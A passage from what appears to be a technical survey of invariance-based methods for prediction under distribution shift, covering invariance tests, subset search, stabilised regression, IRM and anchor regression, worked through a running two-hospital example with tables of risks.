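The proof hides information in digits too small to be of practical use. Suppose that the records give a patient's temperature to thirty decimal places, and that the last digit is even in one hospital and odd in the other. The exact temperature then determines the hospital, so the hospital label adds no information, and the set {temperature} is formally invariant. But the data are almost identical to data without this pattern in the last digit, for which the set may be far from invariant. A test that usually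 rejects the set without the pattern would also usually reject it with the pattern, even though the set is then invariant. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distributions continuous.

Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to samples whose sizes the analyst fixes in advance, such as 100 patients from each hospital. The theorem does not apply to the empty set, because shuffling the environment labels gives a valid test of whether Y has the same distribution in every environment. It also does not apply to features that take only a few values, because the analyst can run this test separately at each value.

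For continuous features, the analyst has to rule out implausible distributions, commonly by assuming that patients with similar features have similar distributions of Y. Under this smoothness assumption, the analyst can group similar patients and shuffle the labels within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies tests of this kind. He et al. note that hidden dependence doesn't seem to explain the frequent failures of popular tests in practice, so a test's performance still needs checking even when smoothness is plausible.

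### The cost of each error

A test can reject an invariant set (a Type I error) or accept an unstable one (a Type II error). In the two-hospital example with the original target (t = 3), an analyst whose test wrongly rejects {1,2,4} may have to use {1,2} instead, which raises the target risk from 0.50 to 1.00. If the test wrongly accepts the full set, that set looks best because its source risk is 0.34, but its target risk is 1.11. At t = 6, its target risk rises to 3.72, while that of {1,2} stays at 1.00. Wrongly rejecting an invariant set raises the risk no further than that of the next-best invariant set, whereas accepting an unstable set can lead to an arbitrarily large loss.

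Unstable sets often look accurate because they include effects of Y that carry a lot of information in the sources. Any rule that picks the most accurate accepted set will therefore tend to favour unstable sets, even though these same effects make them dangerous.

The standard procedure controls only the probability of rejecting an invariant subset. This suits Peters and colleagues' search for causes, because they intersect the accepted subsets, and wrongly accepted ones can only make the intersection smaller. But a predictor that uses just one accepted subset may rely on one that isn't invariant.

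Failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless the test had good power against shifts large enough to matter. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% makes unstable sets easier to accept. In the two-hospital example with 100 patients per hospital, it cuts the power from about 40% to about 20%.

A confidence interval for the change is more informative than a test result of "not rejected". With 100 patients per hospital, the 95% interval for the change in the full set's intercept extends about 0.16 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a shift of nearly 0.5 in X3.

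### Calibration when environments barely overlap

Patel measured how often five test designs wrongly reject the true parents of Y in simulated data. Each simulation had ten features, five environments, a sample size of 2,000 and strong shifts between environments. Y depended on its parents linearly, through a curve that keeps rising, or through a curve that levels off ("saturating"). The tests had a nominal error rate of 0.05.

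| Test design | False rejections, linear | False rejections, rising curve | False rejections, saturating | Power when a parent is missing | Power when an effect of Y is added to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
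| Flexible regression, groups with similar features (selected) | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Selected design with a further adjustment within groups | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The first two designs fail badly, although both are natural choices. The first groups cases by their predicted outcome and compares residuals across environments within each group. But two patients can have the same predicted outcome and very different features, so the environments still differ within the groups, and errors in the regression are misread as instability. The generalised covariance measure's perfect power is uninformative here because it rejected nearly every subset.

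Computing that measure requires predicting the environment from the features. After a strong shift, the features nearly determine the environment, and Patel attributes the failure to this lack of overlap. But reducing the smoothing in the regressions lowered the error rate from 1.000 to 0.133, which suggests that smoothing caused much of the failure. An error rate of 0.133 is still well above 0.05.

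The test Patel selected fits a flexible regression, groups cases with similar features, and shuffles the environment labels within each group. With 150 repetitions, chance alone could explain error rates of 0.067 and 0.060, but 0.087 is slightly too high for chance to explain. Patel calls the test approximately calibrated.

The selected test did worst in the last column, where sets contained the parents and an unstable effect of Y. It rejected these sets only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without groups. Patel accepts this because his search starts with small sets and reaches the parents first. The weakness is more serious for prediction, since an analyst looking for accurate predictors would be drawn to these larger sets. The rates also come only from simulations, and Patel reports that attempts to build a benchmark from real data lost calibration.

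If two hospitals have no patients of similar ages, testing whether age affects the outcome in the same way at both requires an assumption, such as that the outcome changes linearly with age across the gap. Even with partial overlap, methods based on density ratios can perform poorly where one population is common and the other is sparse, according to *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026).

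Larger shifts therefore do not always make a test more powerful. In the two-hospital example, the expected difference in mean residuals grows with the shift in X3 until the shift reaches about 2.4. It then falls, because the pooled regression gives X3 less weight as the feature becomes more inconsistent between hospitals. At a shift of 10, with 100 patients per hospital, the expected difference is 0.19 and its standard error is 0.098. The t statistic is then about 1.9, roughly the same as for a shift of 0.5. Failing to reject does little harm to the pooled predictor, whose weight on X3 is only 0.02, but it would mislead an analyst who took acceptance as evidence that X3 is stable.

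### The margin and the sample size

No finite sample can separate an invariant set from one that is only slightly unstable. Patel therefore assumes an *invariance margin*. Let D(S) be the sum, over the environments, of the squared distance between each environment's embedding and the average embedding. D(S) is zero when S is invariant, and the margin is a γ > 0 such that D(S) ≥ γ for every other candidate set. It measures differences between the sources, whereas the risk margin Δ measures differences between predictors in the target.

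Patel's method first screens the features for those that help predict Y, and then tests subsets of the ones that remain. If the screening keeps all the parents, the method finds them with high probability once the smallest environment has about

n ≳ max{ p log d, [C m(1 + √m)² log(Km/η) / γ]^(1/(2b)) }

cases. Here d is the number of features, p the number of parents, m the number of environments, K the number of candidate sets, η the allowed probability of a large estimation error, and C a constant. The exponent b describes how fast the embeddings' estimation error shrinks, which is in proportion to n^(−b), ignoring logarithms. It is at most 1/2.

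The first term is the number of cases needed for screening, and it grows slowly, only doubling when the number of features goes from 100 to 10,000. The second term is the number needed to estimate the embeddings, and it is usually larger. Halving the margin doubles the number of cases needed if b = 1/2 and quadruples it if b = 1/4. Because the margin is a squared quantity, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many patients even in the simple linear example, where estimation is as fast as possible.

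For a fixed margin, the factor m(1 + √m)² rises from 12 with two environments to 52 with five. But additional environments can also increase the margin by exposing differences that the first two did not show, so they are not necessarily harmful. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a smaller sample may also work.

In Patel's simulations, the test accepted sets that were not invariant when the sample was below the required size. There were 1,000 features, four of them parents, and screening left ten candidates, which form 210 possible sets of four. Only the set of parents could be invariant. The test accepted 25 of the 210 sets on average at n = 500, and 4 at n = 2,000. It is harder still for the test to give the correct result for many sets at once. In the eight small models mentioned earlier, it always accepted the set of parents, but it also rejected every smaller set in only 38%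 of the simulations at n = 500 and 88% at n = 2,000.

### How many environments, and of what kind

Testing invariance requires at least two environments. Beyond that, what changes between environments matters more than how many there are. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models where the mechanism of Y stays fixed, an undisturbed environment plus one intervention on each feature separately is enough to identify all the causes of Y. The separate interventions can be replaced by a single environment that disturbs all the features at once with independent random changes.

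A single intervention on one feature is sometimes enough to identify all the parents of Y. Except for special coefficient values, this works when the feature is itself a parent of Y and every other parent has an arrow into it. The four-feature example does not meet this condition because X1 and X2 are not connected, and a shift in X1 alone left eight candidate sets.

Interventions can also be uninformative. In a counterexample by Peters and colleagues, Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A and the noise in B have the same mean-zero distribution. The first environment has no intervention, the second sets A to 0 and the third sets B to 0. In the first, A's effect through B cancels its direct effect on Y, and in the second A is 0, so in both Y equals the noise in B plus its own noise. In the third, Y equals A plus its own noise. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments,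 and the empty set is invariant even though the experimenter has intervened on both causes. Setting B to a nonzero value would break this invariance by shifting the mean of Y, but setting A to another value would not, because B would change by the opposite amount.

For prediction, the sources need to contain the kinds of shift that will occur in the target. A second source in which X1, X2 and X3 all rise by the same amount would reduce the sixteen subsets to {1,2} and {1,2,4}, while a hundred sources that differ only in X1 would leave eight of them.

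Analysts can sometimes create environments by splitting one dataset. Peters and colleagues show that the error guarantee still holds if Y does not affect the splitting variable, as with a variable recorded before the outcome. The guarantee would fail if analysts split patients by ward and doctors had assigned the wards because of the outcome, since the split would change the distribution of Y given its causes.

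Tests have little power when environments are small. Merging two environments increases the power of the remaining comparisons but hides any difference between the two. Peters and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which environments to merge, or trying several groupings and correcting for the extra tests.

### Why source data cannot confirm target-invariance

When the sources differ only in X1, the full set is source-invariant, but it fails in a target where X3 shifts. No test on the sources can detect this failure, because the source data have the same distribution whether or not X3 shifts in the target. A test therefore accepts the full set with the same probability in both cases, at any sample size.

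*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a bound with a similar structure. It limits a classifier's excess error in new environments by terms that shrink with more source data, plus a term for the distance between the source and target distributions. Collecting more cases from the same sources does not change the distance term.

Even a truly target-invariant set can leave the predictor undetermined. Kühne and colleagues point out that the sources identify the average of Y given X_S only at feature values they contain. If the target includes patients outside that range, the analyst has to extrapolate, and even a perfect invariance test would not show whether the extrapolation is right.

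Source data can still rule sets out, because a set that is unstable across the sources cannot be invariant once the target is included.

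## Searching the subsets and picking the most predictive

Several subsets usually pass an invariance test, but the analyst needs one predictor. The simplest rule is to choose the most accurate subset that passes. This works well when the test is reliable, but when the test wrongly passes some subsets, the rule tends to choose the most harmful of them.

### The most-predictive rule

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues search the subsets as follows:

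1. Split the source data into a part for fitting and a part for validation.
2. For each subset S, regress Y on X_S in the pooled fitting data.
3. Compute the residuals on the validation data and test whether they have the same distribution in every source.
4. If the p-value is above a threshold δ, keep S and record its mean squared error on the validation data.
5. Return the kept set with the lowest error.

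Kühne and colleagues call this rule *invariant most-predictive*. It predicts as well as the stable blanket if the sources reveal every shift that can occur, there are no hidden common causes, faithfulness holds and data are unlimited. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues simulated data with three causes, three other features and 4,000 cases per source. With more than five sources, the search did as well as a regression on the known causes.

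For step 3 they suggest either a kernel test of whether the residuals are independent of the source label or, for Gaussian data, Levene's test. Levene's test is risky because it compares only variances and can miss a difference in means. They justify it by noting that residuals from a regression with an intercept average zero, but this is true of the pooled data and not of each source. In the earlier two-hospital example, X3 reads 0.5 higher in the second hospital, so the full set's residuals have different means in the two hospitals but the same variance. Levene's test would therefore accept the full set about 95% of the time at any sample size.

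### The threshold at its extremes

As δ falls to 0, every subset passes. The search then selects the full-feature predictor, apart from chance differences in validation error.

As δ rises towards 1, every subset fails and the method needs a fallback. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe the method as predicting the mean of Y in this case, but in their experiments they return the subset with the largest p-value. In the original target with t = 3, predicting the source mean has a risk of 3 + 4t² = 39. The largest p-value is more likely to belong to a stable set, but the p-values of invariant sets vary at random between 0 and 1. Using them to choose between {1,2} and {1,2,4} is therefore close to random, although the first has twice the risk of the second.

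The conventional δ = 0.05 has no special status for prediction, because it limits only wrongful rejections, usually the less costly error.

### Why the rule favours false acceptances

With 100 patients in each of the two hospitals, the residual test described earlier accepts the full set about 60% of the time. When it does, the rule will nearly always return the full set, because its source error of 0.34 is well below the 0.50 of {1,2,4}. When the test rejects the full set, it may still accept {1,3,4}, whose source error of about 0.41 is also lower than that of {1,2,4}.

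Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule returns the full set in 60% of samples and {1,2,4} in the rest. Its average target risk is then 0.87 at t = 3 and 2.43 at t = 6, compared with 1.00 for a predictor that always uses the two causes. An analyst who knows the causes can therefore do better by using them than by searching with an imperfect test.

The more subsets are searched, the more likely an unstable one is to be selected. Suppose ten unstable sets are more accurate than the best stable one, and each is tested independently with 90% power. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Tests on overlapping sets are correlated, so the real chance is probably lower, but a search over thousands of subsets can include far more than ten such sets.

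Validation on held-out patients from the same hospitals doesn't help, because X3 is informative there. Holding out a whole source is a stricter test, and Zhang and colleagues use it to choose their method's settings. But in the two-hospital example, a full-feature predictor fitted in the first hospital has a risk of 1/3 + 0.5²/9 = 0.36 in the second, below the 0.50 for {1,2,4}. Holding out a hospital would favour {1,2,4} only if X3 differed between the hospitals by more than 1.22. This test guards against shifts as large as those among the sources, but the target's shift may be larger.

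### Finding causes and making predictions

Invariant causal prediction intersects the accepted sets instead of choosing one. Patel also studies a *minimal rule*, which returns the smallest accepted set and breaks ties by validation error. The table shows the results of the rules on the four-feature example with a perfect test, as sources are added one at a time. The intersection and minimal rules return the same set in every row.

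| Source added | Intersection or minimal rule | Target risk at t = 3 | Most-predictive rule | Target risk at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | no features | 39.00 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.33 |
| X1 shifted | 1 | 11.00 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.33 |
| X2 shifted | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.33 |
| X3 shifted | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.50 |
| X4 shifted | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1, 2 | 1.00 |

When the sources vary little, the intersection rule, which was designed for finding causes, leaves out features that the predictor needs. The most-predictive rule keeps every feature in that case, and drops X3 only once it shifts in one of the sources. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations. Their search selected every feature when the sources all had the same distribution, but if the simulation included interventions on some non-causal features, the search left those out in most repetitions.

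False acceptances also affect the rules differently. They can only shrink the intersection, but wrongly accepting one small set determines the minimal rule's answer, and wrongly accepting one accurate set determines the most-predictive rule's answer. Patel's simulations with ten screened features show the effects on the intersection and the minimal rule. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted on average 0.8 of the ten single-feature sets, none of which was invariant. The minimal rule therefore often selected a single wrong feature, while the intersection was empty. At 2,000, the test accepted no single-feature sets. The minimal rule then agreed better with the true parents than the intersection did (0.50 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect), but it included an average of 0.62 false causes per run, while the intersection included none.

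At a sample size of 1,000, the intersection included an average of 0.38 false causes per run, which Patel traces to runs where the test rejected the true parents.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods for the two goals on their earlier example, where the intersection {1} is not invariant. They added nine irrelevant features and used up to 10,000 cases per source. Methods that estimate the intersection made few false discoveries but rarely returned an invariant set. Methods that search for an invariant set found one much more often but made more false discoveries.

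### Averaging over the accepted sets

Relying on one subset makes the prediction sensitive to a single test result. *Stabilised regression*, by Pfister and colleagues, averages over several subsets that pass two filters:

1. Keep the sets whose p-value for invariance is above a cutoff.
2. Find the most accurate of these, and use bootstrap samples to estimate how much its error varies by chance.
3. Keep only the sets whose error lies within that range.
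4. Average the predictions of the remaining sets with equal weights.

For squared loss, the risk of an average of M predictors f_1, …, f_M with mean f̄ is

R(f̄) = (1/M) Σ R(f_i) − (1/M) Σ E[(f_i − f̄)²].

The average therefore never does worse than a predictor drawn at random from the same list, and it gains most when the predictors disagree. Suppose that {1,2,4} and the full set both pass. At t = 3 their target risks are 0.50 and 1.33, and averaging their predictions gives a risk of 0.625. Averaging halves the error from X3, which divides its contribution to the risk by four.

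But the second filter can remove this protection. In the two-hospital example with 100 patients per hospital, the full set's error of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.034. If the full set wrongly passes the first filter and the accuracy cutoff is at the 1% level, the second filter keeps sets with errors up to about 0.42. This typically excludes {1,2,4} and keeps the full set, along with {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} if they also passed the first filter, and all three of these sets rely on X3. Averaging helps when sets that differ in stability have similar accuracy, but it does little when the unstable sets are clearly more accurate.

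Pfister and colleagues tested stabilised regression on 1,000 simulated linear systems with ten features, five training environments and ten test environments. The shifts in the test environments were up to ten times as large as those in training. In 458 of the systems, some of the features most directly informative about Y were unstable, and stabilised regression had the lowest prediction error. An instrumental-variable method, which imposes invariance by direct optimisation instead of averaging, also generalised in these systems but was less accurate. In the other 542 systems, all of these features were stable, and most methods did about equally well.

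Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes in 2026. Their *stabilised classification* replaces the regressions with classifiers, squared error with log loss, and the invariance tests with versions for binary outcomes. In their light-tunnel experiment, only one subset passed both filters, so the average consisted of a single classifier.

When caution matters more than precision, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions of all the accepted sets separately, or the union of their confidence intervals. For a patient with X1 + X2 = 3, X3 = 6 and X4 = 3, {1,2} and {1,2,4} predict 3, but the full set predicts 4. The disagreement suggests that X3 doesn't fit the other readings.

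### The cost of searching 2^d subsets

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report that a full search took 0.067 seconds with six features and 1.57 seconds with ten. If each subset took as long as in the ten-feature search, a full search would take 19 days with 30 features and 53 years with 40.

Their greedy alternative adds or removes one feature at a time. If any neighbouring sets pass the test, the search moves to one of these with low training error. If none pass, it moves to the neighbour with the smallest test statistic. This took 1.21 seconds with 30 features, but it comes with no guarantee, and the four-feature example shows how it can fail. Suppose two large sources differ as the original source and target do, with a small t, and instability is the change in a set's intercept divided by the standard deviation of its errors. The least unstable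 single feature is {3}, at 0.29t, and adding X4 lowers this to 0.22t. Every neighbour of {3,4} is less stable, and the best of them is {3}. If the samples are large enough for the test to reject both sets, the search alternates between them and never reaches {1,2}, which is perfectly stable.

Screening the features first is often safer. The lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, can discard features that don't help predict Y in the pooled data. Without hidden common causes, the most predictive invariant set needs only features that do help, so in large samples screening doesn't change the result if it keeps all of these features. Pfister and colleagues recommend screening when there are more than about 15 features, followed if necessary by a search over a random sample of subsets. They found that about 1,000 subsets were often enough.

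If the analyst also limits the size of the sets, the number of tests falls much further. With sets of up to four features, Patel's method needs at most 385 tests for ten screened features, but would need about 102,000 for 40. But a larger pool is less likely to miss a cause, and no later step can recover a cause that screening has dropped. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and a sample size of 2,000, screening kept 84% of the true parents on average.

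No shortcut is likely to work in every case, because the search can contain a problem that computer scientists already consider hard. Suppose that Y is the sum of d independent features, an unmeasured cause and noise, all Gaussian with constant variances. A second source raises the mean of each feature j by a_j and lowers the mean of the unmeasured cause by c. Regressing Y on any subset gives each included feature a coefficient of 1, so between the sources the intercept changes by

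(sum of a_j over the omitted features) − c.

A subset is invariant exactly when the omitted a_j add up to c. Finding one therefore means finding which of d given numbers add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. The difficulty in this construction comes from the unmeasured cause, because when c = 0 the full set is invariant and no search is needed. Even when c ≠ 0, many instances are easy, so some methods may still be fast on typical data.

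### Turning the search into an optimisation problem

*EILLS*, introduced in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023), replaces separate tests with a single objective. It chooses linear coefficients β to minimise

Σ_e w_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e w_e (E_e[X_j (Y − β·X)])²,

where w_e is the weight of source e. The first term is the pooled squared error. The second uses the fact that a best-fitting regression leaves errors uncorrelated with every feature it includes. It is zero only if β is the best regression on its own features in every source.

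*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* proves that the estimator reaches the optimal rate for linear regression when there are few features. With an added penalty on the number of features, it also selects the right ones when there are many. The penalty on a feature applies as soon as its coefficient is nonzero, which makes the objective non-convex, and the paper describes its algorithm as computationally inefficient. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact version must enumerate subsets and took more than ten seconds with 15 features.

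*FAIR*, a neural-network method that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, extends the idea to nonlinear relationships. Zhang and colleagues describe it as adversarial. One network predicts Y from selected features, while others are trained to find patterns in its errors within each source. The maximum of E_e[r f − f²/2] over functions f of the selected features, where r is the prediction error, is half the average of E_e[r | X_S]². This is zero only when no function of those features can predict the error. The two-sided optimisation may not settle on a good solution.

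Zhang and colleagues keep the linear model but write the search in a form that standard solvers can handle. They minimise

R̂(β) + γ Î(S) + λ|S|

over subsets S and coefficients β that are zero outside S. R̂ is the pooled squared error and |S| is the number of features. The instability score is

Î(S) = Σ_{e<f} w_ef [ ‖β̂_{e,S} − β̂_{f,S}‖² + ρ(ν̂_{e,S} − ν̂_{f,S})² ],

where β̂_{e,S} and ν̂_{e,S} are the coefficients and mean squared error of a separate regression in source e. The weight ρ sets how much differences in error count relative to differences in coefficients.

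A yes-or-no variable g_j records whether feature j is in the set. If g_j = 0, the coefficient of feature j must be zero in every source. If g_j = 1, the errors in every source must be uncorrelated with feature j. These constraints force the coefficients to be the least-squares ones. The squared difference in errors would normally contain fourth powers of the coefficients, but for a least-squares fit the mean squared error simplifies to

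ν̂_e = mean(Y²) − Σ_j β̂_{e,j} mean(X_j Y),

which is linear in the coefficients. The objective is then quadratic and convex apart from the yes-or-no variables, a type of problem called a convex mixed-integer program.

The solver builds a tree of decisions about which features to include. At each branch it lets the undecided g_j take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting problem is easy to solve, and its minimum value is a lower bound on the objective for every subset on that branch. If the bound is no better than the best subset found so far, the solver discards the branch. With 40 features, discarding a branch after five decisions removes 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, subsets. The difference between the best objective found and the lowest remaining bound is the *optimality gap*. A gap of zero proves that no subset has a lower objective in these data, but not that the chosen set is invariant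 in the target.

Zhang and colleagues also use a heuristic, *coordinate descent*, which goes through the features and adds or removes each one if this lowers the objective. In the four-feature example with a heavy penalty on instability, starting from no features and going through them in order leads to {1,2,4}. Starting with X3 and X4 instead leads to {3,4}, and no single addition, removal or swap improves on it. The heuristic's result does not show whether a better subset exists, so checking this requires the exact solver. In their simulations with up to 50 features, the heuristic was much faster than the exact solver and gave nearly identical coefficient errors, so getting stuck on a worse subset may be uncommon in practice.

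### When the optimisation recovers the causes

With large enough penalties and unlimited data, Zhang and colleagues' method selects the most predictive set of features among those whose coefficients and errors are the same in all the sources. This set is the parents of Y if, for every set containing a feature correlated with the noise in Y, the coefficients or errors differ between at least two sources. EILLS has a stricter condition, which is that the coefficients must differ.

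Both conditions rule out stable effects of Y. In the four-feature example, if only X1, X2 and X3 shift among the sources, X4 violates both conditions, and the method returns {1,2,4} instead of the parents.

With finite data, recovery also requires effects strong enough to detect. Let n be the size of the smallest source, m the number of sources and s the largest number of features allowed in a set. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the parents with probability at least 1 − 7/d if the smallest squared coefficient in the equation for Y exceeds a constant times

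λ + (s log d + log m)/n,

provided that λ is itself at least of the order of the second term and some regularity conditions hold. Stopping the solver early is harmless if the optimality gap is no larger than that order. The number of features enters only through its logarithm, so the statistical cost of extra features is far smaller than the computational one.

In simulations with 20 features, the method found the parents more often as either the sample size or the number of sources increased. With more sources, it needed fewer cases from each to find them reliably. With ten sources of 150 cases each, it found them in over 95% of runs across a wide range of penalties.

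In a larger comparison with ten sources of 500 cases each and up to 100 features, the heuristic version recovered the parents more accurately than seven other methods as the number of features grew. It was also the fastest with fewer than 50 features. Part of its advantage came from limits on two of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues had to screen the data down to ten features for invariant causal prediction and 15 for EILLS, and with 40 or more features there were more true parents than either method could consider.

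The same score speeds up the intersection rule. For each feature k, Zhang and colleagues find the most stable set without k. If even that set is clearly unstable, every invariant set must contain k, so k is a cause. With d features, this takes d optimisations instead of 2^d tests. In simulations with ten features, this method found more true causes than the original while keeping the rate of false findings below the 5% target.

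### Replacing subsets with a learned representation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) avoids the search over subsets by learning a representation Φ that can combine all the features. If w is the prediction rule applied to Φ, the problem is:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w′∘Φ) over all rules w′, for every e.

This problem doesn't require Φ to ignore unstable features, so Φ may rely on differences between shifted features like those discussed earlier. The constraint can also hold for useless representations. Patel notes that a constant representation is invariant whenever Y itself has the same distribution in all the sources, so the choice of representation then depends on the risk term.

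The constrained problem is hard to solve, and the usual practical version, IRMv1, weakens it further. It fixes the rule to multiply the prediction f(X) by 1 and adds a penalty based on how much a slightly different multiplier would improve the fit in each source. For squared loss, the penalty is zero when

E_e[(Y − f(X)) f(X)] = 0 in every source e.

That is one equation per source, however many features f uses.

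In the two-hospital example, the pooled full-feature regression satisfies both equations exactly. Its residuals average 0.08 in the first hospital and −0.08 in the second, and its predictions average −0.08 and 0.08. The product of the two averages and the covariance between residuals and predictions are both the same in the two hospitals, so the expectation in the equation is too. Pooled least squares makes this expectation average to zero across hospitals of equal size, so it is zero in each. Because the regression also minimises the pooled risk, IRMv1 returns it for any penalty size and any shift in X3.

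Zhang and colleagues add that IRM's optimisation is sensitive to starting values and settings. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features, a linear version of IRMv1 selected four features per run at a sample size of 2,000, and none of them was a true cause. If the multiplier rule could also adjust its intercept, the shift in X3 would show, because the best intercepts in the two hospitals differ by 0.16.

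## Keeping features that are only partly stable

A search over subsets can only keep a feature or drop it. If the analyst can bound how far an unstable feature will shift, it is usually better to keep the feature and give it less weight. Dropping it amounts to giving it zero weight, which is optimal only when the shift has no bound.

### The best weight for a bounded shift

In the four-feature example, suppose that X3 may read too high or too low in the target by an amount s, which can be anything up to t in size. Give X3 a weight of w and split the remaining 1 − w equally between X1 + X2 and X4, which are equally accurate readings of Y. (Weights that don't add up to 1 only increase the error.) The risk is

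(1 − w)²/2 + w²(1 + s²),

which is largest at s = t or s = −t. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero at that point gives

w = 1/(3 + 2t²), with a worst-case risk of (1 + t²)/(3 + 2t²).

| Largest shift t | Best weight on X3 | Worst-case risk with that weight | Worst-case risk of the full-feature predictor | Risk of {1,2,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
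| 1.22 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 1.333 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 11.444 | 0.500 |

In the third row, t² = 3/2, and the full-feature predictor and {1,2,4} both have a worst-case risk of 1/2. Giving X3 a weight of 1/6 lowers this to 5/12. Neither subset is the best choice for any limit between zero and infinity, although the advantage of partial weighting over {1,2,4} is already small at t = 3.

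The analyst has to choose t, and may choose badly. With the weight of 1/6, the risk is 0.375 + s²/36. If nothing shifts, this is 0.375, slightly more than the full-feature predictor's 0.333, and it stays below 0.5 until the shift reaches 2.12. If the shift is 3, the risk is 0.625, compared with 1.333 for the full-feature predictor and 0.5 for {1,2,4}. Underestimating the shift therefore raises the risk much less with the reduced weight than with the full one.

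### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, base the limit on the shifts among the sources. An *anchor* A is a variable that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects, such as a label for the hospital or the experimental batch. Subtract the overall average from every variable, and let r = Y − b·X be the prediction error with coefficients b. The method chooses b to minimise

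E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²],

where r_A is the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the source label, r_A is simply the average error in each source. The first term then measures the errors within sources, and the second penalises differences in average error between them.

The tuning parameter γ sets the size of the penalty. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. With γ = 0, it ignores differences between sources, as if each had its own intercept. As γ grows, it approaches a predictor whose average error is the same in every source, if one exists. For any γ, we can compute the predictor by multiplying each source's averages by √γ, leaving the deviations from those averages unchanged, and running ordinary least squares.

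Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model the objective is exactly the worst-case risk over a bounded set of shifts. Let the matrix M record how strongly the anchor moves each variable, including Y and any hidden variables. The set contains every shift v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, the target may shift in the directions in which the sources already differ, by up to √γ times the typical size of those differences.

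In the earlier two-hospital example, X3 reads 0.5 higher in the second hospital, so each hospital is 0.25 from the midpoint. Anchor regression then protects against shifts in X3 of up to t = 0.25√γ from that midpoint, and it returns the weights in the table above. Protection up to 1.22 needs γ = 24, and up to 3 needs γ = 144. Raising γ gradually moves the full-feature predictor towards the one based on the stable blanket, {1,2,4}, which it approaches as γ grows without limit. This requires no test for invariance. With finite data, raising γ also magnifies chance differences between the hospitals. With 100 patients in each, the average error in X4 will typically differ by about 0.14, and the method treats this as a small shift in X4.

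The method can also help when no subset is invariant. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with one feature X and a hidden cause H, where the anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and the noise terms have variance 1. Neither {X} nor the empty set is invariant here. In the target, a shift replaces A, and the risks are as follows:

| γ | Coefficient of X | Risk with no shift | Risk with a shift of 1.8 |
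|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 |
| 1 (pooled regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 |
| infinite (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same risk however large the shift in X, but it beats γ = 5 only for shifts above 3.46. If the target shifts H instead of X, the causal coefficient's risk is no longer constant. In a second example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the hidden cause shifts, and the direct causal effect predicts worse than pooled regression at every shift size.

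One can also choose γ without a causal model. If the features, the outcome and a continuous anchor are jointly Gaussian, setting γ to 3.84 (the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom) minimises the error level exceeded at only 5% of anchor values. This interpretation assumes that the target's anchor value comes from the same distribution as the sources'.

### What the sources must reveal

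Anchor regression protects only against directions of shift that appear in the sources. If two sources differ only in X1, the full-feature predictor has the same average error in both, so the penalty is zero. The method then returns that predictor for every γ and gives no protection against a shift in X3.

If X1, X2 and X3 all rise by the same amount between the two sources, a large γ gives the predictor (X1 + X2)/4 + X3/4 + 3X4/8. This is the stable combination described earlier, which fails if only X3 shifts. Data from two sources show only one direction of shift, whatever the value of γ.

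Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that coefficients that are the same for every γ can have a causal meaning, but only under further assumptions. One is that an anchor acts directly on every feature. This assumption fails in the case where only X1 differs, and there the four coefficients stay at 1/3 for every γ even though X3 and X4 are effects of Y.

Anchor regression also misses shifts that change only the variance. Suppose X3 has the same average error in both hospitals, but its error variance is 1 in the first and 1 + v in the second. Every predictor then has the same average error in both hospitals, so raising γ doesn't change the pooled fit, and the weight on X3 stays at 1/(3 + v).

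Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) that compares whole risks instead of average errors. It minimises

R_0(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e [R_e(b) − R_0(b)],

where R_0 is the risk in the source with the lowest risk, and the weights ω_e add up to 1. Setting γ = 0 fits the predictor to that reference source alone, γ = 1 gives pooled least squares, and larger values penalise coefficients that raise the risk in the other sources.

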